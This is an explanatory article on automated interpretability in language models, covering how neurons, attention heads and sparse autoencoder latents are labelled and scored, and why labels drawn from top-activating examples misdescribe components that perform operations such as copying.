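# Labelling neural network components that perform operations rather than represent concepts

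## How language models are built and how their parts are labelled automatically

Automated labelling, also known as automated interpretability, is the use of a language model to write short, plain descriptions of the parts of another neural network. The networks behind chatbots have far too many parts for people to inspect by hand. The usual method is to run the network on a large body of text, find the passages on which a given part is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Typical answers are "legal clauses" or "place names", which suit parts that respond to a particular subject. Other parts copy an earlier word, make a predicted word less likely, keep track of position or adjust how confident the network's output is. They do this whatever the text is about, so labels that name a subject describe them badly.

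### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). At every position, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early labelling research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "We won't stop" into the four tokens We, won, 't and stop.

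The model looks up "stop" in a table called the embedding, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary token. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, while many newer models encode position later, inside attention. At this point the vector contains no information about the words before "stop". It then passes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL), each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Each part takes in a rescaled copy of the vector, computes something and adds the result to the original vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and every token position has its own.

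Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. GPT-2 XL has 25 of them in each layer. Write x(i) for the residual stream at the current position i. From x(i) the head computes a query, Qx(i), and from each position j up to and including i it computes a key, Kx(j), where Q and K are matrices fixed in training. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is a score for position j. A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i,j), which are positive and sum to one. Q and K make up the head's QK circuit, and they settle which positions it attends to. What the head writes once it attends there depends on two further matrices, V and O, the OV circuit. The head adds this to the residual stream at i:

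Σⱼ A(i,j) · O V x(j)

At the token "stop", a head might put most of its attention weight on "'t" and write a vector that means roughly "a negation came just before". Another head with the same QK circuit but a different OV circuit would attend to the same token and write a different vector.

The MLP works on each position separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, define a neuron as one of the MLP's intermediate dimensions, of which there are typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. GPT-2 XL therefore has 6,400 neurons per layer. A neuron has a vector of input weights, r, and a vector of output weights, w, both as long as the residual stream. It computes

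a = f(r · x + b)

and adds a·w to the stream. The number a is the neuron's activation, b is a constant that works as a threshold, and f is a function that leaves large positive values almost alone and flattens negative ones to around zero. If r points partly towards "this token is stop" and partly towards "a negation came just before", and the threshold is high enough, the neuron is active only when both hold. The credits of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, list the discovery of a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2. (Llama and Gemma models multiply f's output by a second weighted sum of x, so their neurons can also have large negative activations.)

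After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard size. The unembedding is a matrix with one vector u(t) for each vocabulary token t. The dot product of u(t) with the rescaled residual stream is the token's score, called its logit. A final softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

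### Sparse autoencoder latents

Neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several kinds of text with no evident connection. Feldhus and Kopf give the common explanation, superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of several neurons, and each neuron helps encode several concepts.

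Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second, smaller network with a single hidden layer, trained to reproduce the language model's activations. For an activation vector x, such as the residual stream after some layer, the encoder computes z = f(Ex + b) and the decoder rebuilds x as approximately Dz + c. The vector z is much longer than x, but training forces almost all of its entries, called latents, to zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) labelled latents from SAEs in which z had up to 262,000 entries, with fewer than 60 non-zero on a typical token. Like a neuron, a latent has an input side (its row of E) and an output side (its column of D, the decoder direction). Unlike a neuron, it is part of a description of the model's activations rather than part of the model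 itself, and two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different latents.

Neurons, attention heads and SAE latents all receive labels, and "component" serves as the general word for them.

### The standard pipeline

Researchers first labelled neurons automatically in vision networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), for example, matched neurons in image networks with entries from a list of 20,000 common English words. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues extended the idea to language models, using GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received text excerpts with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. It wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the phrase alone, and the label was scored by how closely these predictions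 matched the actual activations.

They did this for all 307,200 neurons. In a summary under the same title, OpenAI said that just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3 per cent, scored 0.8 or more and that the vast majority scored poorly. It described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The company hoped eventually to use this method to interpret its largest models and detect safety problems before and after deployment.

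Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, built the open-source version, and their procedure illustrates how such pipelines generally work.

They first ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, together with SAEs trained on them, over 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens, and stored the non-zero activations of every latent. Some rare latents were lost at this step. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, 15 per cent of those in an average layer never activated in the sample, so there was nothing to label them from.

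For each remaining latent they picked 40 exemplars, the excerpts shown to the labelling model. Each exemplar was 32 tokens long, which the team expected to be too short for some latents. The choice of exemplars affects the label a good deal. One latent was active on the word "buffer" and, more weakly, on "buff" and "Buffy". When the labelling model was given only the strongest activations, its label described only the concept of a buffer. With exemplars sampled across the whole range of activations, the label also covered the weaker cases, and its detection score (explained below) rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the wide sample made the label worse. The strongest exemplars were plainly about food and leftovers, and the label derived from them scored 0.89. The label from the wide sample was a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54.

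The explainer, the model that writes the label, was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Its prompt put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed their activation strengths below each exemplar. Its instructions were to describe concisely the text features common to the exemplars and not to list alternative interpretations. Labelling a million latents this way cost about $200, excluding scoring.

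### Two ways to score a label

In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, a language model called the simulator reads a label and some text that the explainer did not use, then predicts the component's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if a hypothetical component is active on "stop" only directly after "don't" or "won't", a simulator given an accurate label should predict activation on the first "stop" in "We won't stop at the bus stop" but not on the second.

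| | We | won | 't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word stop" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from "road transport" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The label "the word stop" has a correlation of 0.65, and "road transport" has −0.22. A label that mentioned the negation would have let the simulator predict the true row and score 1. The score also depends on the choice of text. On "We won't stop asking", the broad label "the word stop" would also have scored 1. EleutherAI used a very similar example in a July 2024 post on an early version of its pipeline to argue that simulation penalises overly broad labels too little.

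Detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced as an alternative that needs less computation, drops the token-by-token prediction. A scorer model reads the label and a handful of whole excerpts, and predicts whether the component is active anywhere in each one. One of the worked examples in their prompt has a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", and five excerpts. They concern the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski, the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end at Louisiana State University, the rules for advertisements on videos, and a line-up of tackles and guards. The component is active in only the first and last. A scorer that also marked the defensive end excerpt as active, an easy mistake given the label, would be right on both active excerpts and two of the three inactive ones. The average of those two rates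 is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The full procedure uses 100 active excerpts per latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 inactive ones. On one Gemma SAE, the median detection score was 0.74, against 0.51 for labels assigned at random. With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost $588 per 100,000 latents, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation. Detection and simulation scores measure somewhat different things, since a label can identify the right kind of passage without specifying the exact token. A variant called fuzzing falls between the two. It marks particular tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place.

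A high score does not guarantee that a label is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 paper on the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL, reports high error rates even among the highest-confidence labels.

### Ablation and logit attribution

Simulation and detection both test when a component is active, not how it affects later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and its activations would look the same in both cases. Researchers have two standard tools for studying a component's effects.

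Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a study of vision networks, replaces the neuron's activation with 0. Researchers also use the component's average activation over a corpus, because zero can lie far outside its normal range and disturb the model for that reason alone. Suppose the model gives 90 per cent of its probability to capitalised tokens after a full stop, but only 60 per cent when the neuron is ablated. That supports the capital-letter reading. If capitalisation stays the same but the model gets worse at ending paragraphs after a certain number of sentences, that favours the counting reading. Ablation captures the component's effects through every route to the output, including any compensation by later layers. It requires new runs of the model for each component, so testing hundreds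 of thousands of them takes a lot of compute.

Logit attribution needs no separate run for each component. It rests on the residual stream being a sum. At the last layer, x is the embedding plus everything that every head and neuron has added to it, and the unembedding takes a dot product with that sum. If one treats the final normalization as division by a fixed number s (and folds its learned weights into u), the logit of token t splits into one term per component. For a neuron with activation a and output weights w, the term is

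a · (u(t) · w) / s

One ordinary run of the model on a text gives the values of a and s for all components. The product u(t) · w depends only on the model's weights, so computing it doesn't require running the model. Computing it for every token t projects the output weights onto the vocabulary and gives a ranking of all tokens, from the one the neuron raises most to the one it lowers most. For an SAE latent, the decoder direction takes the place of w. The tokens at the top of the ranking are often called the component's top logits.

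Sometimes a component's top logits and the text that activates it fit the same label. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for components of open models, lists a component that is active on pieces of Welsh and Gaelic words and whose top logits include "Cym", "Wel" and "Gael". In other cases only the top logits show a clear pattern. EleutherAI describes a latent in the small model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation marks, among which the explainer found no pattern. Its top logits were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words. After the explainer was shown these, it changed its label to one about female pronouns.

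Logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. If an early neuron acts mainly by changing what later heads and neurons compute, its top logits can be close to noise.

### Current practice

The procedure has changed little since 2023, despite the many papers about it. In a November 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf found that most methods still start from the text on which a component is active and have a general-purpose language model write the description. SAE latents are now a standard target alongside neurons, in the hope that each latent will have one meaning. Some newer methods give a component several descriptions instead of one. *NeuronScope* (2026) goes further by having several language-model agents propose labels for a neuron and revise them based on its measured activations. Attention heads are studied less, and one approach to them uses no exemplars, instead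 inferring from a head's weight matrices which tokens it maps to which.

Evaluation has changed more. Feldhus and Kopf see frameworks that test a label against both inputs and outputs becoming the norm, though they add that most automated scores remain correlational. The scores are also less reliable than their wide use implies. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that choices such as the evaluation corpus and the random draw of exemplars affected scores more than the type of SAE did. Detection was the most robust of the four scores they tested.

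Some routine labelling now also uses evidence from a component's outputs. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a method modelled on one that Anthropic uses, gives the explainer the tokens on which a component is most active, the tokens that follow them, 24-token excerpts around the peaks and the ten top logits. The site publishes the explainer's working notes, including a set on a component whose top excerpts came from medical research, a question about a zip archive, a shooting competition and a person's name. The explainer looked for a shared topic and found none. It noted that "Sho" came before "oting" and "Pak" before "Tong", then suggested that the component might pick out the opening piece of a word or phrase and predict what commonly follows, which is a description of an operation.

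## What it means for a component to have a computational role

A concept label names the subject matter that a component is active on, such as "place names". A functional label describes when the component acts, what operation it performs, what it operates on, and what effect this has. A component has a computational role if its behaviour is best described as an operation that stays the same while the content it applies to changes. The usual example is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The copied token might be "flour" in a recipe and "tenant" in a lease.

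Having a computational role differs from representing something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which a representation is a part inside a system whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The paper separates the vehicle, which is the neuron or direction that carries the information, from the content, which is what the information is about. (Researchers use the word "feature" for both, which causes some confusion.) The vehicle of a place-name latent is a direction in the residual stream, and its content is place names. An induction head has no fixed content of this sort, because it only moves information that comes from the prompt, such as "flour" in a recipe.

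### Three marks of a computational role

In clear cases, computational components differ from place-name latents in three ways: their operation stays constant, a relation triggers them, and they affect a quantity rather than particular tokens. Each property has counterexamples.

A swap test makes the idea of a constant operation exact. Take a text T and exchange two tokens throughout, so that every "flour" becomes "tenant" and every "tenant" becomes "flour". Write πT for the new text, and Δ(T) for the list of changes that the component makes to the logits, one number per vocabulary token. An ideal copying component satisfies

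Δ(πT) = π Δ(T)

where the π on the right exchanges the entries for "flour" and "tenant". The boost that went to one word now goes to the other, and nothing else changes. A place-name latent fails if the swap is between "London" and "carrot", because it is no longer active at the same place in the text. It more or less passes if the swap is between "London" and "Lima". The mark therefore comes in degrees, according to how wide a range of swaps leaves the operation intact.

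A component can have a wide range without having a computational role. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines latents in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many of those in the early layers are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Such a latent should stay active after almost any swap of one noun for another, yet "content words" is a good concept label for it. A component with a narrow range can also have a computational role. One latent in the model's last layer has its strongest effects on tokens such as "RI", "rb" and "RR", and 98 of the top 100 begin with R. No swap will redirect its effects to words that begin with M. But those tokens share no subject matter, and the natural label is an operation on the spelling of the next token.

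A component has a relational trigger if its activity depends on where a token is or how tokens relate to one another, rather than on which token it is. Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. One paragraph-tracking latent behaved the same after they inserted extra line breaks, which suggests that it tracks actual paragraphs rather than newline characters. But distance from the start of a paragraph is a fact about the text, which is outside the model, so a position latent may well represent something by the philosophers' definition. A "don't stop" neuron would also have a relational trigger, and "encouragement to keep going" would be a fair concept label for it.

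Some components with no evident subject matter also lack a relational trigger. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the combined activation of two latents closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is neither a position nor a relation between tokens. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Ablating the two latents lowers the entropy, so they affect the model's uncertainty as well as varying with it.

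A component can change the entropy of a model's predictions just by strongly favouring one token, so a change in entropy does not by itself show that the component performs an operation. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 1.20 bits. Doubling all three reduces the entropy to 0.64 bits and keeps the tokens in the same order, whichever tokens they are. Adding 2 to the first logit alone reduces it to 0.40 bits. The criterion therefore has to require a change that does not single out particular tokens. Even this is not sufficient, because a component that was active only on legal boilerplate, where the wording is predictable, might sharpen the model's predictions in general, and "legal boilerplate" would completely describe its trigger. The criterion is not necessary either, since induction heads perform an operation but raise the logit of one particular token.

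Combining the three marks into one definition doesn't help much, because requiring all three would exclude induction heads and accepting any one would include the content-word latents.

### Context-binding latents

Some latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B seem to be about a definite subject in any one text, but the subject changes from text to text. Sun and colleagues call them context-binding latents. They stay active over long unbroken stretches of text. They come in pairs whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair amounts to a single line in the residual stream, with one latent for each direction. When a text changes topic, activity often switches from one latent in a pair to the other.

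The table describes three pairs. The last two columns give the share of verdicts in a steering experiment that were "unclear", one for reference phrases from the same text and the other for reference phrases from other texts.

| Pair | Topics in one text | Topics in another text | Unclear, same text | Unclear, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12: 7541 and 2009 | casino facts; looking for a buyer | healthcare; a press conference | 4.3% | 71.1% |
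| Layer 12: 14906 and 14599 | descriptions of a game; the teams and who won | sunrise; years or locations | 5.1% | 71.7% |
| Layer 13: 15275 and 11449 | children's mental health; mentions of a podcast | a restaurant chain's promotions; financial measures | 2.9% | 70.4% |

The experiment tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. The researchers gave Gemma passages of at least 400 tokens and, for each passage, collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent was active. The model then continued the passage three times, once normally and once with steering towards each latent of the pair. To steer, the researchers removed the residual stream's components along the pair's directions at the last token, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which latent's phrases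 each continuation resembled more, or whether this was unclear.

Steering succeeded if it moved the judge's verdict in the intended direction, compared with the verdict on the normal continuation. If steering had no systematic effect, about half of the changed verdicts would move in the intended direction. For the layer 13 pair in the table, 81.5 per cent did, and for latents 14906 and 14599, 76.5 per cent did. The researchers then replaced the reference phrases with phrases from other texts on which the same latents were active. For the eleven pairs with the best steering results, the "unclear" rate rose from 2.4–5.1 per cent to 53.1–79.8 per cent.

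That rise is weaker evidence for context-binding than it looks, because a continuation of an article about casinos will resemble phrases from that article more than phrases about healthcare or podcasts, whatever the latents encode. The changed verdicts are more informative because the judge had to choose between two sets of phrases from the same passage.

Sun and colleagues raise the possibility that each latent instead represents one general property that is hard to put into words. If latent 7541 meant something like "the particular thing under discussion", it would be active on casino facts in one text and on healthcare in another, and steering towards it would make the model bring up whichever of them the passage was about. The steering results fit this interpretation about as well as they fit context-binding.

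The labels that Gemini wrote for latent 7541 don't settle the question either. It produced narrow labels when given five exemplars from one text, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", and vague ones when the five came from different texts, such as "Referring to a specific concept or phenomenon by its name or a descriptive phrase". Some of this loss of precision is expected, since exemplars from one text can make any latent's label too narrow. But seven of the ten vague labels in the paper contain the word "specific", and four of those seven concern things that the text names or identifies. This might reflect a real general property, or it might be how a language model describes any set of phrases with little in common.

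Whether these latents count as computational depends on which reading is correct. If they bind to context, the operation is constant (keeping track of the current topic) and the content varies, as a variable in a program holds different values at different times. If they carry a general property, their content is fixed and they should be labelled with a concept, though English has no ready phrase for it. Some may have no single role. The team suspects that certain frequently active latents are noisy mixtures of rarer ones, and it could explain fewer than half of the frequently active latents in its study.

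*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a control could help to separate the readings. In Gemma 3, a newer Google model, the team found a direction in the residual stream that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a short exchange in which the user announced that it was "opposite day", the true and false answers switched sides. One explanation was that the direction encoded a more general property that normally coincides with the truth, roughly which answer is the correct behaviour. The team therefore fitted a new direction to ordinary and opposite-day examples together. In later conversations this direction kept basic science facts mostly on the correct side, but answers about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, still switched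 sides. The general property could explain the first reversal but not these later ones.

Sun and colleagues report no comparable control. One possible control would be to check whether a candidate general label, such as "the particular thing under discussion", predicts which latent of a pair is active in new texts. If it did so reliably, there would be little reason to speak of binding.

### Kind or description

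Some evidence suggests that semantic and computational components differ in kind, so that one could sort a model's components into two groups. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried roughly this for SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using only the weights. They count a latent as semantic if the tokens it most promotes form a tight cluster, such as spelling variants of one word. (A second version of the test uses the tokens that most strongly activate the latent.) About a quarter of the Gemma latents passed.

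Liu and Deng looked for computational roles in the QK circuits of the next layer's attention heads. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention goes to ten latents. To check that this matters when the model runs, they removed query specialists and measured the change in attention. The median change was between 43 and 2,161 times as large as for comparison latents, depending on the model and layer. They conclude that there is a semantic population of latents that writes to the model's vocabulary and a computational one that writes to the next layer's attention.

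The paper's data make the division less clean. The paper applied the attention test to all latents, including those that had passed the semantic test, so a latent can belong to both populations. Semantic and non-semantic latents overlapped substantially on a graded measure of attention. The non-semantic ones scored higher on average in most layers of Gemma, but semantic latents could score higher in the early layers of Llama. The semantic measures also have no natural cut-off. The paper set each threshold at the median of one chosen layer, so the figure of a quarter partly reflects that choice. These results fit better with two properties that a latent can have to varying degrees than with two kinds of latent.

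On the opposing view, whether a component represents a concept or performs an operation depends on how one describes it. Every component has a trigger and an effect, and one can describe either by its subject matter or as part of an operation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by comparing the directions they read with the direction they write, and they point out that this works without treating those directions as concepts. One of their example neurons detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". One could fairly label its trigger "Ireland" and its effect "Dublin", while "supplies the capital when the country comes up" describes an operation. Even an induction head could have the concept label "repeated text".

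Williams and colleagues lend this view some support, although they discuss how to divide a network into parts, not how to label them. They reject the assumption that there is one true division. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a brain cell as a basic event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. A division should be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

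The same standard shows why the choice of label is not arbitrary. Using only concept labels to predict what an induction head will copy would require a list of every subject that a text might repeat. A single sentence about copying predicts it better. For a place-name latent, "when a place name appears, add the place-name direction" is hardly an improvement on "place names". Both kinds of description are available, but how much one improves on the other is a fact about the component. The difference between an induction head and a place-name latent is therefore real, but it is one of degree, and the context-binding latents fall somewhere in between.

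The right label also depends on what the label is for, because a component's trigger and effect can suggest different labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is active on forms of the word "primary" and has the same forms as its top logits. The label "the word primary" is enough to predict when the latent is active. Strongly amplifying it, however, made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had words for hair as its top logits, but none of those words were among the tokens that most activated it. With the right amount of amplification, the model wrote fluent sentences that mentioned hair.

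Few of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled had both a trigger and an effect that matched their top logits. "Primary" and "hair" are both ordinary subject matter, so this result does not separate semantic latents from computational ones. The middle layers, where the context-binding latents are, scored low on both trigger and effect. In those layers, the tokens that activate a latent and the tokens it promotes are both unreliable guides to its label.

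## Why labelling from top examples misdescribes computational components

Labelling a component from its most active texts works well when the component responds to a single subject. The procedure rests on five premises, which papers seldom spell out because a place-name latent satisfies them all:

1. The texts on which a component is most active are representative of all the texts on which it is active.
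2. Each exemplar contains whatever triggered the component.
3. What the exemplars have in common is what the component is about.
4. Knowing when a component is active, or which tokens it promotes, is enough to know what it does.
5. A high score confirms the label.

A computational component can violate any of these premises. Exemplar windows are often too short to include a distant trigger, and a wrong label can still score well. But labels can also be wrong when the window includes the trigger and the scoring is sound, because the other premises can fail independently.

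### An invented example: "surnames"

Suppose a model has an induction head that copies only when the repeated token is a content word. (The head and its data are invented.) It writes almost nothing elsewhere, so the size of the vector it writes can serve as its activation.

The corpus is mostly news reports, which often repeat people's surnames. All ten of the head's strongest examples contain a repeated surname. In one, "Lindqvist said" appears twice, and the head is active on the second "Lindqvist", where it raises the logit of "said". The explainer is given the ten excerpts with a surname marked in each, and it outputs the label "surnames". The table compares that label with the head's behaviour on four new sentences.

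| Sentence | Active tokens expected from "surnames" | Tokens on which the head is active | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh apologised before Marsh resigned. | both "Marsh" | second "Marsh" | "apologised" |
| Okafor thanked the voters yesterday. | "Okafor" | none | none |
| Stir rice often, or rice sticks. | none | second "rice" | "often" |
| Rain fell on the empty harbour. | none | none | none |

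The label correctly predicts whether the head is active at all in the sentences about Marsh and the harbour, but not in those about Okafor and the rice, an overall result no better than guessing. The label also wrongly predicts that the head is active on the first "Marsh", and it doesn't indicate that the head will promote "apologised". The functional label "when a content word recurs, promotes the token that followed it earlier" is correct for every row.

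The label "surnames" would do far better on text like the exemplars. If the active test excerpts were news reports that repeat a surname and the inactive ones contained no names, a scorer using the label could classify every excerpt correctly. The Okafor and rice sentences reveal the error because each has a surname or a repetition but not both.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a real latent with a similar trigger, called "'board' is next by induction". It activates on repeats of a phrase but not on the first occurrence. A label based only on the token it predicts would be "board", which leaves out the repetition.

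### What the strongest activations leave out

The ten strongest exemplars in the invented case all came from one kind of text. The most direct measurement of what such a sample misses comes from image networks. For *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a test set. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26 per cent of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5 per cent and the top tenth for 31 per cent. Some neurons also responded to different things at different strengths. One responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals.

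These figures probably overstate the problem for SAE latents. The 15 top images made up only 0.03 per cent of the test set, so each had more than eight times the effect of an average image. The total also sums absolute changes, so it includes tiny effects on thousands of images. And SAE latents are inactive on nearly all text, so there is less activity outside the top examples to miss.

There is also some evidence from language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that removing a concept by masking a whole neuron damaged other concepts more than masking only the range of activations associated with the target concept. This suggests that a neuron's meaning can vary with how strongly it activates.

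Paulo and colleagues provide the best comparison for labelling itself. They labelled more than 500 latents from exemplars chosen in different ways. Labels written from the strongest exemplars alone scored lower on average, in both detection and fuzzing, than labels written from a random sample or from an equal number of exemplars from each tenth of the activation range. The last two methods gave very similar scores. Labels written from the strongest exemplars were better at ruling out inactive excerpts, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. The team notes that scoring on only the strongest excerpts would have hidden this difference.

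Human evaluation often has the same limitation. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such studies ask raters whether a label matches the inputs that activate the neuron most. A rater who saw the ten news excerpts would approve the label "surnames".

Some recent papers no longer label from top examples alone. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the SAE trained on several layers or models together, still uses the ten highest activations but adds 15 examples of zero activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer some of the most strongly activating documents, some of the most weakly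 activating and some that do not activate the latent.

Sampling across the range can only draw on texts in the corpus. Feldhus and Kopf warn that the dataset limits what descriptions can cover, which they call an "interpretability illusion". If the corpus contained only news, the copying head's weaker exemplars might also be about people. In a mixed corpus they would include recipes and leases, so "surnames" would no longer fit, and the explainer would have to find what a person, a pan of rice and a tenant have in common. The resulting label could be vague, like the sentence about prepositions that a wide sample produced for the latent most active on food and leftovers.

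### Shared content is not always the trigger

Explainer prompts steer the search towards subject matter. The prompt in *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, assumes that the neuron activates on "some particular word/words/substring/concept". *C2R* (2026) gives human annotators almost the same instruction, with four sample labels that cover the word "knows" in rhetorical questions, verbs about decisions and preferences, the substring "Ent" at the start of words, and text about government economic policy. The rhetorical-question label shows that a label may include a condition on context, but no sample describes a relation between tokens, such as repetition. The prompt in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* suggests the same word, similar words and punctuation as possible patterns, and requires a label shorter than 20 words.

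An explainer that follows such instructions will tend to supply a subject whether or not the component has one. One of the unselected labels that Paulo and colleagues print, for a latent in the first layer, begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most English nouns. The label's fuzzing score was 0.56, close to the median of 0.51 for randomly assigned labels, so in this case the score does suggest that the label is poor.

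Labels on public databases vary in quality. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses examples from Neuronpedia to train a model that writes labels directly from a latent's decoder direction. The team considered Neuronpedia's labels too variable in reliability to use unfiltered, so they had a language model score how coherent the pattern in the exemplars was, how specific the label was and how consistently the exemplars supported it. They kept only the labels that scored well enough. "Surnames" could easily pass such a filter, since it is specific and fits every exemplar.

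Even when the examples share a clear subject, that subject may not be enough to activate the component. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. For each latent in a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they collected 15 examples, most from the top of the activation range, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth.

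Poor imitation does not seem to explain the failures. Human raters, who were not told which texts had failed to activate their latents, judged 79 per cent of 62 such texts indistinguishable from the exemplars, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts. In preliminary trials, adding an automatic label to the generation prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

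The 82 latents are only 6 per cent of the well-scored ones, and there is more than one possible reason they don't activate. One is feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs in which a general latent such as "math" fails to activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does. That is a gap in the latent's coverage, not a hidden operation. But the study may also have missed latents with distant triggers, since it dropped those that often stopped activating once their exemplars were shortened. This exclusion and a filter for rare latents left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled.

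A property shared by the top examples can also be close to the right one without matching it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares the set of tokens that begin with a given letter to the grouping that an SAE forms around them, for 36 SAEs and all 26 letters. The two were roughly equal in only 5 per cent of cases. In 55 per cent, the most common result, the SAE's grouping held almost all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's set. The SAEs had learned something more like "the letter near the start". An explainer shown mostly tokens beginning with "b" could easily miss this.

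More exemplars of the same kind would not correct the label "surnames", because surnames and repetition occur together in all of them. Text that contains one without the other would help, such as a passage that mentions a surname once, but random inactive excerpts seldom provide it. Paulo and colleagues note that most of their latents are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the data, so a random inactive excerpt is unlikely to contain the token that the latent responds to. Without that token, the excerpt cannot show whether the latent responds to it everywhere or only in certain contexts.

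### When triggers and promoted tokens are not enough

Even if the explainer correctly identifies the trigger as "repeated content words", the label leaves out the copying. Another head could be active on exactly the same tokens and make a further repetition less likely.

A list of promoted tokens would not supply the missing information, because an attention head, unlike a neuron, has no fixed output vector. In the invented example, the head promotes "said", "apologised" and "often" in different texts. These words have no more in common than the surnames and the rice.

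Even for SAE latents, which have a fixed output vector, the trigger can be much harder to describe than the effect. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, and these positions have no simple description. To predict them, an explainer would have to approximate everything the model computes up to that layer. The latent's detection score was only 0.6.

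The team therefore also wrote labels for latents' effects and scored them by intervention. They changed a latent while the model was generating text, then measured whether a language model assigned the label a higher probability given the resulting text than given normal output. This score correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing score, so latents with poor trigger labels had, if anything, slightly clearer effects. Some latents that look uninterpretable from their top examples may be interpretable from their effects on the output.

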